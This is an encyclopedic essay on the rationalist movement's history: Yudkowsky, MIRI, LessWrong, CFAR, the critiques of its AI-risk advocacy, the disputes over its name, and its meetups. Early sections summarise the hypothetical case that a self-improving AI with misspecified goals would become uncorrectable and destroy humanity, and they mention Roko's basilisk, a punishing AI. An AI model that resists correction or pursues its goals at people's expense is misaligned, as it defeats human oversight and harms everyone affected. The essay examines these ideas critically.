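# The rationalist community and AI-risk advocacy: origins, organisation and public reputation

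## Who the rationalists are and how the movement began

The rationalist community is a social movement whose members try to form more accurate beliefs and act on them more effectively. Many of them also think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. The movement formed around LessWrong, an internet forum that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky opened in February 2009. It is now active on several blogs, in local meetup groups and above all in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Rationality community*, a reference page on the EA Forum, which serves the related effective altruism movement, lists the community's interests as Bayesian epistemology (treating beliefs as probabilities that evidence should revise), cognitive bias and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). It names Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist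 who blogs under that pen name, as the community's main influences.

Yudkowsky had been writing about superhuman AI for ten years when he began his essays on reasoning, and he wrote them partly to find people who could help him with AI. Promoting good reasoning and warning about AI were one project from early on, which is why people who doubt the rationalists' reasoning can so easily come to doubt their warning about AI, and vice versa.

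### The Singularity Institute and the fear of AI

Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, according to a profile in DT Next. He taught himself to program and found company online among the Extropians, a mailing list of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He was enchanted by the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, and wanted to build the AI himself. By 1999 he ran his own mailing list for people with that aim. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the "original parent" of his own and passed on a complaint that the Extropians spent too little time on what to do now.

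Another list, SL4, followed. The letters stand for "Shock Level Four", the most startling grade of future technology, which Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to discuss calmly. Issa Rice, who wrote the first version of Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, used the list's archive to date the first email to 6 February 2000, though the community's own wiki has "around 2001". In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute later became known for warning against superhuman AI, but it began with a plan to build one. On its tax forms the founders gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

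Yudkowsky used the word "Friendly" for an AI whose goals are benevolent. In his 2001 design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a mind equal or superior to the human one would help or harm the world, and proposed an architecture meant to secure the good outcome. At that point he still thought of Friendliness as something to include just to be sure. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), his account of how he changed his mind, is unusually self-critical. He had been trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical device that forces certain outcomes to occur. When he compared the device with natural selection and human intelligence, he saw that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. He is unsure of the order of events, or even of the year, and a reader who had been there thought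 he had dated the change about a year too late.

The argument Yudkowsky took from this became the community's basic case for alarm. On this account, an intelligent system predicts which actions lead to which outcomes, ranks those outcomes, and takes the actions that lead to the ones near the top. Intelligence doesn't determine the ranking, so the same kind of system could pursue human happiness or a universe of paperclips, depending on what its makers put in. A more capable system is better at bringing about the outcomes it ranks highly, and one that can improve its own design may soon become impossible for anyone to correct. Since people cannot easily write down everything they value, a ranking that looks sensible to its programmers will probably leave out something humans need, and the system will then use up the world for its own purpose without any malice. Yudkowsky gave his own 1997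 AI design as an example, concluding that it would have wiped out the human species and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Readers objected immediately. A commenter called Roko argued under the essay that many minds, including his own, are not optimisers of this kind, and that he knew of no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves become optimisers. He gave the example of a toy program that switches for ever between two states and so prefers neither. Another commenter, Shane, answered that the program maximises the value of alternating. Roko replied that if whole histories count as the thing valued, every agent is trivially a maximiser and the description becomes uninformative. Yudkowsky granted that humans do not fit the model but maintained his point. The objection does not seem to refute the part of the argument that says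 a machine can be very capable and have goals that are bad for people, whether or not it is a maximiser. It does more to weaken confident predictions of what such a machine would do, and much of the later disagreement about how likely catastrophe is depends on how confidently one can make such predictions.

### From AI to the teaching of rationality

The mailing list was not supplying the researchers the Institute needed. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told SL4 in April 2003 that he was looking for "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. The same year he published a long beginner's guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability explained below. In a memoir, *My recollection of how this all got started*, a member of the list claims some of the credit, saying that Yudkowsky wrote the guide out of frustration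 at the member's failure to do basic Bayesian reasoning.

LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* gives the same account. Yudkowsky tried to teach the list, gave up, and worked on AI safety alone. When he made less progress than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such work required, until a culture existed that could find and train new researchers. The account is unsigned and dates from long after the events, and a community might well tidy up its own origins. But the 2003 message already contains the plan, three years before the essays, which is good reason to believe the account.

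Yudkowsky first found a real audience on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on human error that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog, according to the archived encyclopaedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and an early list of 21 contributors included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Michael Huemer and the economist Justin Wolfers. The community's founding texts, the Sequences, are essays on reasoning, science and AI that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, mostly for this blog. In 2015, MIRI collected more than 300 of his posts in an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

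Two definitions are central to the Sequences. In *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". He compares the first to drawing a map that matches the territory, and he sometimes calls the second "winning". The values can be anything a person cares about, including other people's welfare. Philosophers use the second term a little more modestly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, even if bad luck then causes her to fail. Yudkowsky's wording emphasises results, which invites the question of whether rationalists do in fact win.

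A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, meaning that people repeatedly err in the same direction. In an example Yudkowsky takes from experimental psychology, people told about a man named Bill may rate "Bill plays jazz" as less probable than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". This is a mistake, because every accountant who plays jazz is also a jazz player, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Yudkowsky thought such errors bore directly on human survival. His draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), begins by observing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and that anyone who destroyed it would probably be surprised to find they had. If disaster is likely to come by mistake, studying the mistakes people make could help prevent it.

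Bayes' theorem gives the standard against which he measured belief. Suppose that a condition affects 1% of people, and that a test detects 80% of cases but also comes out positive for 8% of people who do not have the condition. Among 10,000 people, 100 have it, and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, 792 test positive as well. That makes 872 positive results, of which 80 are true, so a person with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having the condition:

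P(condition | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092

People can easily guess far too high if they look at the 80% and forget how rare the condition is. The 1% is the prior probability, the 9% is the posterior, and rationalists call moving from one to the other updating. The calculation is simpler in odds. A positive result is ten times as likely for someone with the condition as for someone without it, so it multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99. A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first's, would raise the odds to 100:99, or about an even chance.

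Yudkowsky concedes that no one can carry out the full calculation for most real questions, and he gives this as the reason the subject needs a whole site rather than a page of axioms. In practice rationalists follow the rule roughly. They assign a probability to a belief, estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false, and adjust the probability accordingly. The medical example is easier than most because somebody has counted the patients. Nobody has a count of civilisations that built superhuman AI, so the prior and the strength of the evidence are both matters of judgement, and two people can apply the rule correctly and reach very different probabilities.

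### LessWrong and the scattering of its members

By late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing at length on *Overcoming Bias* about whether a self-improving AI would abruptly leap ahead of the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". A few months later Yudkowsky used his old posts to seed LessWrong, a new forum where anyone could register, post, comment and vote, and *Overcoming Bias* became Hanson's own blog. A test version of LessWrong went up on 26 February 2009, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. In its review of 2009, as quoted in Timelines, the Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

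From February 2010 to March 2015, Yudkowsky also serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. It drew many readers to the forum and some donors to MIRI. When MIRI asked nearly all of its donors of more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, four named the story.

At its peak LessWrong had over 15,000 page views a day, according to LessWrong Wiki. Around 2013 many of its core members stopped posting, and the wiki attributes this mostly to success. MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to return to research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation that had taken its name in 2012, did most of its work offline, and a growing number of members lived near one another in the Bay Area and could talk in person. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, where they could write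 about subjects that might not suit LessWrong. The best known of these blogs was Scott Alexander's *Slate Star Codex*, which he began in February 2013. Harassment also gave members a reason to stay away. Moderators banned users in 2014 and 2015 for harassing others by mass downvoting, and in December 2016 they switched downvotes off for a time.

By 2016 the wiki's editors were describing "arguably a fall". *My recollection of how this all got started* describes the old site in those years as link posts and a few people keeping it running, but argues that the scattering helped the community because members could no longer lean on Yudkowsky and had to organise themselves. A team that included Oliver Habryka rebuilt the forum and opened it for public testing in September 2017 as LessWrong 2.0, and it recovered. In January 2021 Alexander replaced *Slate Star Codex* with a successor, *Astral Codex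 Ten*. Since the scattering, no single site or leader has represented rationalists as a whole.

### Where the community ends

The name "rationalist" causes confusion because it also refers to an older school of philosophy. The seventeenth-century rationalists Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz held that reason can establish important truths without help from the senses. LessWrong rationalists start from observation and revise their beliefs as they observe more, which is closer to what that school's opponents, the empiricists, recommended. Some members prefer the term "aspiring rationalist" out of modesty.

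Effective altruism overlaps much more with the rationalist movement. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, whereas rationality in Yudkowsky's sense serves whatever goals a person has. People in the two movements can also disagree about AI. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of effective altruism, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

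The rationalist community drew its first members and much of its early subject matter from transhumanism, but a person can want to correct biases without wanting to live for ever or merge with a computer. AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, has moved the furthest from its rationalist beginnings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2009, and from then on students could come across the idea without visiting the forum. The field now includes people who have never read the Sequences and people who think extinction is unlikely.

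None of these boundaries is sharp, because the community keeps no list of members. Critics can therefore count everyone who has used its ideas, while defenders can disown anyone who embarrasses it. Hanson started the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, but he kept his own site when the forum opened and argued against Yudkowsky in the debate about AI. The title pages of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) list Hanson as an economist at George Mason University with a research post at Oxford. Ben Goertzel would seem to be a central figure, since he became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, but his work there went into OpenCog, a project to build general AI, and he stepped down in 2010 after the Institute had lost interest in it. The philosopher David Chalmers sounded like a friendly outsider when he wrote, answering questions on Reddit in 2017,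 that he had "seen a lot of interesting ideas come from the 'rationalist' community".

The SL4 memoirist is even harder to place. They joined the lists in the late 1990s, moved to Berkeley, shared a house with another SL4 veteran and wrote about AI safety on LessWrong. But they have never attended a CFAR workshop, thought many Berkeley rationalists were bad at rationality, and helped to start a breakaway tendency called post-rationality. They came round to effective altruism with the words "yeah sure, I'm an EA I guess".

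## What the community wrote about its purpose and its name

In March and April 2009, during LessWrong's first weeks, Yudkowsky wrote *The Craft and the Community*, a series of essays on what a community of rationalists should do and how it might go wrong. The series deals mostly with teaching, testing and the behaviour of groups, but one essay, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, explains what this has to do with AI. He argues that many causes would gain if people reasoned better, because it takes "a little more rationality than usual" to see the case for them. Atheism is his obvious example, and he thinks campaigners for legal marijuana would also benefit if people understood their own motives and gave more weight to inconvenient facts. He calls his own institute "an unusually extreme case", because slow progress there had turned him to teaching.

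Yudkowsky's essays contain all the parts of the argument, though he doesn't set it out in steps. Advanced AI could destroy humanity, and the danger is hard to judge because nobody has ever seen such a machine. Ordinary habits of thought go wrong on questions like that. Teachers can train people to think better, and people with that training will recognise the danger. Some of them will work on it. If all of this is true, someone who cares only about AI still has good reason to spend years writing about probability and bias.

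He had already applied the same plan to religion in *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, published on 12 March 2009. He compares religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, because talking people out of religion leaves the bad reasoning behind it in place, just as removing the canary leaves the gas. He therefore asks what people could be taught, without mentioning religion, that would raise their general standard of reasoning until religion sank below it. But this plan has the teacher decide in advance which belief good reasoners should give up. If the pupils learn everything and stay religious, either the lessons have failed or religion is more reasonable than the teacher thought, and the image of a rising waterline leaves room only for the first explanation. A teacher who expects good reasoners to worry about AI can make the same mistake.

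Yudkowsky seems to have seen some of this danger, because he attached conditions to the plan. He expected many of the rationalists he created to take no interest in AI, and wrote that this was fine. People who taught rationality on behalf of a cause should be able to stop talking about the cause for a while, however important they thought it was, and should take arguments about which cause matters most to special venues outside the main discussion. The community could stop recommending any group that refused to share its recruits with other causes.

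Yudkowsky's reasoning was partly about fundraising. The incoming president of an organisation he doesn't name had noticed that its message, "This is the best thing you can do", worked badly. The X-Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for feats of technology, did far better by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do". Yudkowsky thought claiming to be the best cause mainly raises the burden of proof. Donors keep separate mental accounts rather than calculating the best use of every dollar, so hearing about another good cause may increase the total they give. He therefore wanted AI to be one cool project among several, at least in the places where people came to learn rationality.

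### Whether the steps hold

Even people who worry about AI disagree about how hard the danger is to see. One of them argued on LessWrong that the basic case is very simple, because machines that are smarter than people can outsmart them and cause them trouble. This writer found that other users reacted badly to the suggestion that people outside the community might work this out for themselves and be worth cooperating with. If the basic case is that simple, people don't need training in rationality to understand it, and the community's role is less special than its founding argument claimed.

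The Institute's full case was much more complicated. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why he did not recommend the Institute to GiveWell's donors. He argued that its scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance", meaning that many separate things had to be true together. It required a sudden jump to general AI, and it required that AI to be an agent, which acts on the world by itself. Programmers might instead build a tool that lists options with a score for each and leaves the choice to people. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Yet he also believed that releasing an all-powerful AI agent without prior experiments would very likely end in disaster, however carefully its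 makers had designed it. He accepted the simple worry but rejected the detailed forecast and the plan that depended on it. Training in judgement is probably more useful for the forecast than for the worry, but careful people also disagree most about the forecast.

The claim that ordinary reasoning fails on such questions is easier to defend, though it doesn't favour either side. In his talk "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, Yudkowsky used the conjunction fallacy, the error in the case of the jazz-playing accountant, as one of his main examples. People also make this error with stories, which seem more believable as they gain detail. A blogger covering the event for The New Atlantis (2009) thought the example ridiculous, because a plausible story is not necessarily a probable one. That objection is fair when an experimenter asks which story sounds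 more plausible, but weaker when people are ranking probabilities and still get them the wrong way round.

A sceptic about AI can use the conjunction fallacy just as well as Yudkowsky can. If a story of AI catastrophe has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, although a listener may find every step convincing. Karnofsky made roughly this complaint. Believers can answer that there are many other ways for things to go wrong, so the total risk is higher than the risk in any single story. Learning about the fallacy isn't enough to decide which of these corrections matters more.

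Yudkowsky doubted whether anyone knew how to teach better reasoning. He complained that rationalists got less systematic training than a first-degree black belt gets in hitting people, and that people who called themselves rationalists didn't seem to get much out of it. He borrowed a warning from the philosopher Gillian Russell about martial arts schools in which students rarely find out whether their techniques would work in a real fight, but defer to the master and trust what they have spent years practising. Yudkowsky thought a school of rationality could easily develop the same problems. He also pointed to the competing schools of psychotherapy, whose founders had gained prestige by having students rather than by showing better results.

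His remedy was to invent three kinds of test. A reputational test is a real problem, such as running a hedge fund, on which a school can succeed or fail in public, though nobody can tell exactly which part of the teaching was responsible. An experimental test is one that a researcher can give to each of a hundred students. An organisational test has to be good enough for an institution to use on its own people even when they have strong reasons to cheat. He thought the craft would advance only as far as these tests allowed. He also warned that the theorems of probability and decision theory describe a perfect reasoner, and that no theorem guarantees better decisions with each small step towards perfection. Someone who has learned to find flaws in other people's arguments but not yet in their own might well be worse off than before.

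Three years later Karnofsky looked for success on the reputational test and didn't find it. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that the writer could play. He wanted to see successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or an accumulation of wealth and power. A commenter writing as one of the Institute's own people took the point seriously, and wondered whether keeping a small business going for five years was better training than any lesson on bias. These were impressions, and only experiments could show whether the training works.

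Karnofsky is also the best counterexample to the last step, the claim that people who learn to reason well will come to support the Institute's work. He knew the material, agreed with nearly all of it, and thought that the Institute's work would, if anything, increase the risk of extinction. Replying that he hadn't really learned to reason well would make the claim true by definition, and nobody could then use it to persuade an outsider.

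### Agreement about AI as the test of rationality

Karnofsky thought something like this was already happening. He wrote that when others rejected the Institute's arguments, it often seemed to conclude that those people had inferior general rationality, rather than that it should sharpen or re-examine the arguments. He expected such an organisation to hire people who already agreed with it, listen mostly to them, and become too confident in untested theories.

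Bayes' theorem shows why this would hurt a group that wants outsiders to take its warning seriously. Suppose that a well-trained reasoner who studies the question has an 80% chance of endorsing the warning if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the danger is real, so it multiplies the odds of danger by four. Now suppose that members no longer consider anyone who rejects the warning a good reasoner. Everyone who still counts will endorse it whether or not the danger is real, so an endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. These numbers are invented, and the real effect would be milder. If members discounted only half of the dissenters, the factor would fall from four to about 2.7. Even so, outsiders learn less from members' agreement as a community selects more strongly for it.

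In 2009 Yudkowsky worried that atheists, programmers, libertarians and science-fiction fans were terrible at working together, partly because they voiced every disagreement and kept quiet when they agreed. He wanted rationalists to be willing to say aloud that someone was right. This is good advice for people with a project to finish, but it is riskier when their agreement is supposed to be evidence that they are right, because they need to have reached it independently.

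It is hard to tell from what members wrote how far agreement became a test. The response to Karnofsky is evidence against the charge. Commenters praised his post warmly, and one wanted the Institute to hire him or someone like him. The Institute's executive director replied that most of the objections were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. Another commenter picked up on the admission that the Institute had neglected the basics of running a non-profit, which any beginner's handbook covers. If its staff had missed those, the commenter reasoned, perhaps they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers because they had missed some basics there too. At least some members were therefore willing to let evidence about the Institute's competence affect how much they trusted its views on AI.

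One early commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was not the only person to have thought of a dangerous singularity, and asked why the others weren't raising the alarm or supporting the Institute. The Institute's supporters had pointed Karnofsky to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as endorsers, but he had found no statement in which either endorsed its specific views, and from hearing them speak he thought they disagreed with it. A community that counts its members' agreement as evidence for a claim ought to count the silence of informed outsiders as at least weak evidence against it, even though people keep quiet for many reasons.

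The question became practical at CFAR, which had started with a reputation for teaching rationality to anyone, whatever cause they supported. One of the people who ran it later recalled that its first workshops, in 2012, included a class or two on AI safety, and that the staff then dropped the subject from the official programme. This person still cared a great deal about AI. They wanted Bayes' theorem in the curriculum partly because it helps people follow the argument about AI, and the same motive affected their choices about whom to admit. Teaching Bayes' theorem is unobjectionable, since it is just as useful to a doctor, but choosing students with AI in mind affects who ends up in the community and therefore how much weight the community's agreement deserves.

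CFAR's leaders stated the priority openly in December 2016. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, wrote that poor "collective epistemology" (how people think together) hindered efforts to make AI safe more than a shortage of people who endorsed them. CFAR would therefore concentrate on the fairly small groups trying to reduce existential risk. It wanted to reach AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks".

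Salamon linked to a mission statement headed "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". Signal-boosting means spreading a message to more people. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast of an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. So CFAR was promising to improve people's judgement rather than recruit believers, which is a good answer to the charge that it wanted agreement.

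Commenters quickly noticed that lower Brier scores are better, so "boosting" them would make people's forecasts worse. One commenter also showed that the score barely separates good from bad forecasts of very unlikely events. If such an event happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores about 0.98, and a person who gave it one chance in a million scores about 1.00, although the second forecast was much worse. A logarithmic score, which takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability, gives about 4.6 for the first and 13.8 for the second. People who worry about rare catastrophes have good reason to want a score that separates these forecasts clearly. Nobody would be left to score forecasts after an extinction, so forecasters can only practise on smaller questions and hope that the skill carries over.

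A lawyer who had attended one of the first training camps in 2011 made the fullest case against the change and planned to stop donating. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked almost entirely with people who worried about AI, and socialised with them too, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported the worry. They would also have no easy way to notice if they were failing, because AI risk has no measure comparable to the global temperature or the number of nuclear warheads that governments have secured. And if CFAR trained the leading experts in its own methods, few of them might still be able to tell CFAR that it was failing.

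Defenders of the change replied that people can plan together much better when they all know that the others put AI safety first. They added that anyone who wanted a neutral organisation could start one, probably with CFAR's help. Someone replying for CFAR said that the general workshops would continue, partly because a varied and independent community kept the art honest and partly because CFAR needed the money. The lawyer's argument seems stronger the less finished CFAR's methods were, and everyone involved agreed that they were unfinished. People who share an opinion can be taught a proven method without distorting it, but if they are still looking for the method, they may mistake their opinion for it.

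Two weeks later, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Zolayvar (2016) put up for discussion the statement that CFAR had partly turned to AI safety. Salamon disliked the wording and replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", adding that she hadn't worked out how to say it clearly. The two aims can be compatible, since someone may believe that the best way to help with AI is to follow the evidence wherever it goes, even if it leads away from AI. But such a person only finds out whether they mean it when the evidence does lead away from AI, and their concern about existential risk then gives them a reason to stop following it.

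One commenter under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* had a more personal objection. They thought the warning about AI was damaging the reputation of rationality, whereas people usually ask whether the damage runs the other way. They supported rationality completely but were very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI, and had been willing to attend a CFAR workshop partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. In their social circle AI safety had "a huge image problem", and the reaction they most feared was "oh, the basilisk people?" This referred to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010 about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it.

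### The dispute over "rationalist"

Yudkowsky ended *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* by suggesting that supporters of small, scattered causes might "gain much from identifying ourselves also as rationalists", because they would then be more likely to find ten like-minded people in any given city. In the same weeks he warned against a group of "rationalists" (his quotation marks) who congratulate themselves on being reasonable and blame an unreasonable society for holding them back. He wrote that rationality was supposed to help people win anyway, and that the world's unfairness was no excuse for losing.

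Many early members cautiously called themselves "aspiring rationalists". When others began to drop "aspiring", one member was alarmed because the shorter name seemed to imply that they were already rational. A defender answered that calling yourself a theist doesn't mean you think you are God. On this view, a rationalist is someone who believes in rationality or aims at it. Bertrand Russell had used the word this way in an essay on why he was a rationalist, where he said that people were not yet completely rational and probably never would be.

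Part of the disagreement comes from the suffix "-ist", which can describe someone who practises something, like a dentist or a cellist, or someone who believes in something, like a theist or a Marxist. People who hear "rationalist" in the second sense take it for a statement of values, while those who hear it in the first expect some skill. One commenter preferred the first sense, arguing that there are bad dentists, so a bad rationalist could also use the name honestly. But most people who call themselves cellists can play the cello, and Karnofsky had asked for evidence of skill.

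Opponents of the name thought outsiders would hear it as a boast. According to one, nobody is even decently rational, which is more or less what LessWrong exists to point out, so anyone who seems to claim otherwise will come across as dishonest or deluded. This member also suggested that people distrust such claims because lobotomies, the demolition of city neighbourhoods for motorways and much else were defended as scientific or rational in the twentieth century. Calling your own side rational and the other side ignorant wins arguments so effectively that many listeners have learned to be suspicious of it.

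This sounds plausible, but members who write about how outsiders hear the word are mostly guessing. Their posts are reliable evidence of what they meant by it and what harm they expected it to do them. The commenter who dreaded the question about the basilisk didn't say that anyone had asked it. The posts also come from people who liked the name well enough to stay, and somebody who heard a boast and left would not have written one. One would have to ask outsiders to learn whether the boast puts them off or whether they would object to the ideas under any name.

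By 2020 the argument had moved on to what "rationalist" referred to. One member observed that the word had begun as a name for anyone who practises a method of finding the truth, including many scientists who have never heard of LessWrong or dislike it, but had since become the name of a social group. The member's parents, or people in the San Francisco technology industry, would know a rationalist only as an acquaintance who was "into that". The member wanted separate terms, and had begun to reserve "rationalist" for people who had seriously studied how to find the truth and to call the social group "LessWrong folk" or the Berkeley community. Somebody replied that outsiders would go on calling all of them rationalists.

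The change matters for reputation because one word now refers to both the method and the people. If some rationalists behave badly, a listener may conclude that trying to correct one's biases is a bad idea. The shared word can also help the group, because a newcomer who admires the method may see the group's opinions on AI as part of it and trust them more than the group has earned.

In another exchange, a defender of the plain word "rationalist" pointed out that members of a guitar club don't call themselves aspiring guitarists, because they either play or they don't. By the same reasoning, someone who deliberately examines their own thinking, and solves hard problems in the world as a result, is a rationalist. A former CFAR employee replied that guitar playing is easier to judge, since anybody can hear it. The former employee claimed to fit the definition perfectly, yet people had told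 them to their face that they were not a rationalist. They asked whether Elon Musk was one, since he appears to care about what is true and about being effective, and guessed that most members would find him a less natural example than Yudkowsky. If so, members were partly judging by style and status. The reply seems right, because the five people whom the defender named as clear examples were all well known on LessWrong, which the definition doesn't mention.

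### Softer names and new ones

Some members have always wanted to bring back "aspiring rationalist". They think the extra word reminds people that forming accurate beliefs takes effort, while "rationalist" on its own sounds like membership of a subculture. Other members think the longer name gets the grammar wrong. They argue that a libertarian is someone who values freedom, whether or not they are free. If a rationalist is likewise someone who values rationality, an aspiring rationalist is someone who hopes to value it one day. Others found the name too long and predicted that speakers would always drop the first word. Suggested replacements included "rationalescent", modelled on "adolescent", and "endevrat", for someone who endeavours to be rational.

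The most thorough proposal for a new name, *Let's Rename Ourselves The "Metacognitive Movement"*, appeared about a year into the COVID-19 lockdowns. In it, a member complained that "rationalist" sounded self-congratulatory, already belonged to the seventeenth-century philosophers, and seemed to rule out intuition, tradition and emotion, which the community accepts as sources of information. The member preferred "metacognitive", from the word for thinking about thinking, because it sounded humbler and would connect the community to an academic literature on how people monitor and regulate their own thought, including research suggesting that teachers can train the skill and that it improves performance. The member added that if the community couldn't coordinate on a better name, that would raise worries about its ability to solve more important problems.

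Commenters reasonably objected that thinking about thinking is a means, while "rationality" in Yudkowsky's sense names the goals. People sometimes do better by reflecting less, and a group named after reflection might find that harder to admit. Another commenter defended the old word because its connection with the Enlightenment made them think of idealists in a barbarous world. They said they would rather be a "rat" than a "cog", the obvious short forms of the two names. They also disliked "movement", because a movement has a common ideology and they didn't want LessWrong to have one.

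The proposer had also thought of a reason to keep "rationalist", and found it more convincing by the end of the discussion. The name's hint of superiority might be useful, because it implies that existential risk is urgent and that people who neglect it are not being rational. Terms such as "aspiring rationalist" and "rationalish" would then be tactical, ways of "making ourselves small" when members want to avoid awkwardness. This accusation of evasiveness is too broad, since many people who prefer "aspiring" plainly mean it. But if the proposer is right about what "rationalist" implies, the name builds the disputed conclusion about AI into the definition of a rational person, which makes the community's agreement on that conclusion worthless as evidence. Using the name might add some urgency to an advocate's case but lose the listeners who wanted to be persuaded.

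None of the replacements caught on. The EA Forum gives four names for the community, and all of them contain "rationality" or "rationalist". One long-standing member who had avoided the label for most of their life eventually accepted it for that reason. They argued that nobody had chosen the name, so they couldn't refuse it in protest at poor judgement, as they could if a company had chosen it. Outsiders needed a word for a recognisable group, as they had for the existentialists and the New Atheists, and a member who rejects the word only confuses the listener. To bring back "aspiring", the member would have to correct everyone every time, which would be very annoying. This is probably the best argument for keeping the name, and it holds even if the name isn't a good one.

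Some people avoid the problem by describing their distance from the group. "Rationalist-adjacent" usually means that someone reads the blogs or has friends in the community but doesn't want to call themselves a member. The label can be accurate, and it also lets people associate with the community without having to answer for it. A "postrationalist" has typically learned the community's ideas and come to think that explicit reasoning and probabilities have narrower uses than rationalists suppose. Postrationalists tend to be more interested in intuition, meditation, ritual and the body. The line between the two groups is unclear, because plenty of rationalists meditate and few would say that intuition is useless. The former CFAR employee who asked about Musk was content to leave it unclear, and wrote that rationalists were getting great results predicting COVID case numbers while the writer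 was getting great results helping people overcome social anxiety and depression.

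## How local groups, workshops and venues are organised, and what they do for AI-risk advocacy

Rationalist meetups are open to people who don't call themselves rationalists. Scott Alexander tells readers of *Astral Codex Ten* that they are welcome even if they hate the blog and everything it stands for, although he tries not to choose such people as hosts. Volunteers run the meetups at very little cost. The expensive work happens mostly around Berkeley, where two small charities, CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure, have taught, published, introduced and provided space for many of the people who now warn about AI.

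### How a meetup starts

Many cities have a regular group, and twice a year Alexander advertises their next meetings all at once. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026) that many readers are vaguely interested but don't go until he makes a big deal of it, and that some of those who try it become regulars. Anyone willing to host fills in a form with a place, date, time and email address. They also answer a few questions about how excited they are, which help to decide between two volunteers in the same city. Skyler, whose title is Meetups Czar, handles the details, and the LessWrong team makes an event page for any host who hasn't made one.

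After that, the hosts are mostly on their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), Alexander advises them to bring a sign and blank name tags, and to ask about a recent post if they can't think of anything to talk about. He tells them not to plan a workshop for a first meeting, because people will probably just want to chat. Collecting email addresses and setting the next date turn a single meetup into a local group, and he suggests doing both before everyone goes home, since agreeing on a date is harder by email.

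Volunteers arranged meetups in 171 cities in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024). Screwtape and Alexander (2025), in *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, put the autumn 2025 figure at over 180, and Alexander gave the same figure for spring 2026. These figures count cities with a planned meetup, and attendance is much harder to estimate. Sydney's host expects 10 to 30 people. Baghdad's host had tried a few times before and nobody had come, so the host would turn up only if readers got in touch first. Beijing's host had no idea whether the city had any readers. If every city drew as many people as Sydney, one round would attract roughly 1,800 to 5,400. That is only a guess, because some American groups may be far bigger than Sydney's and many others must be smaller.

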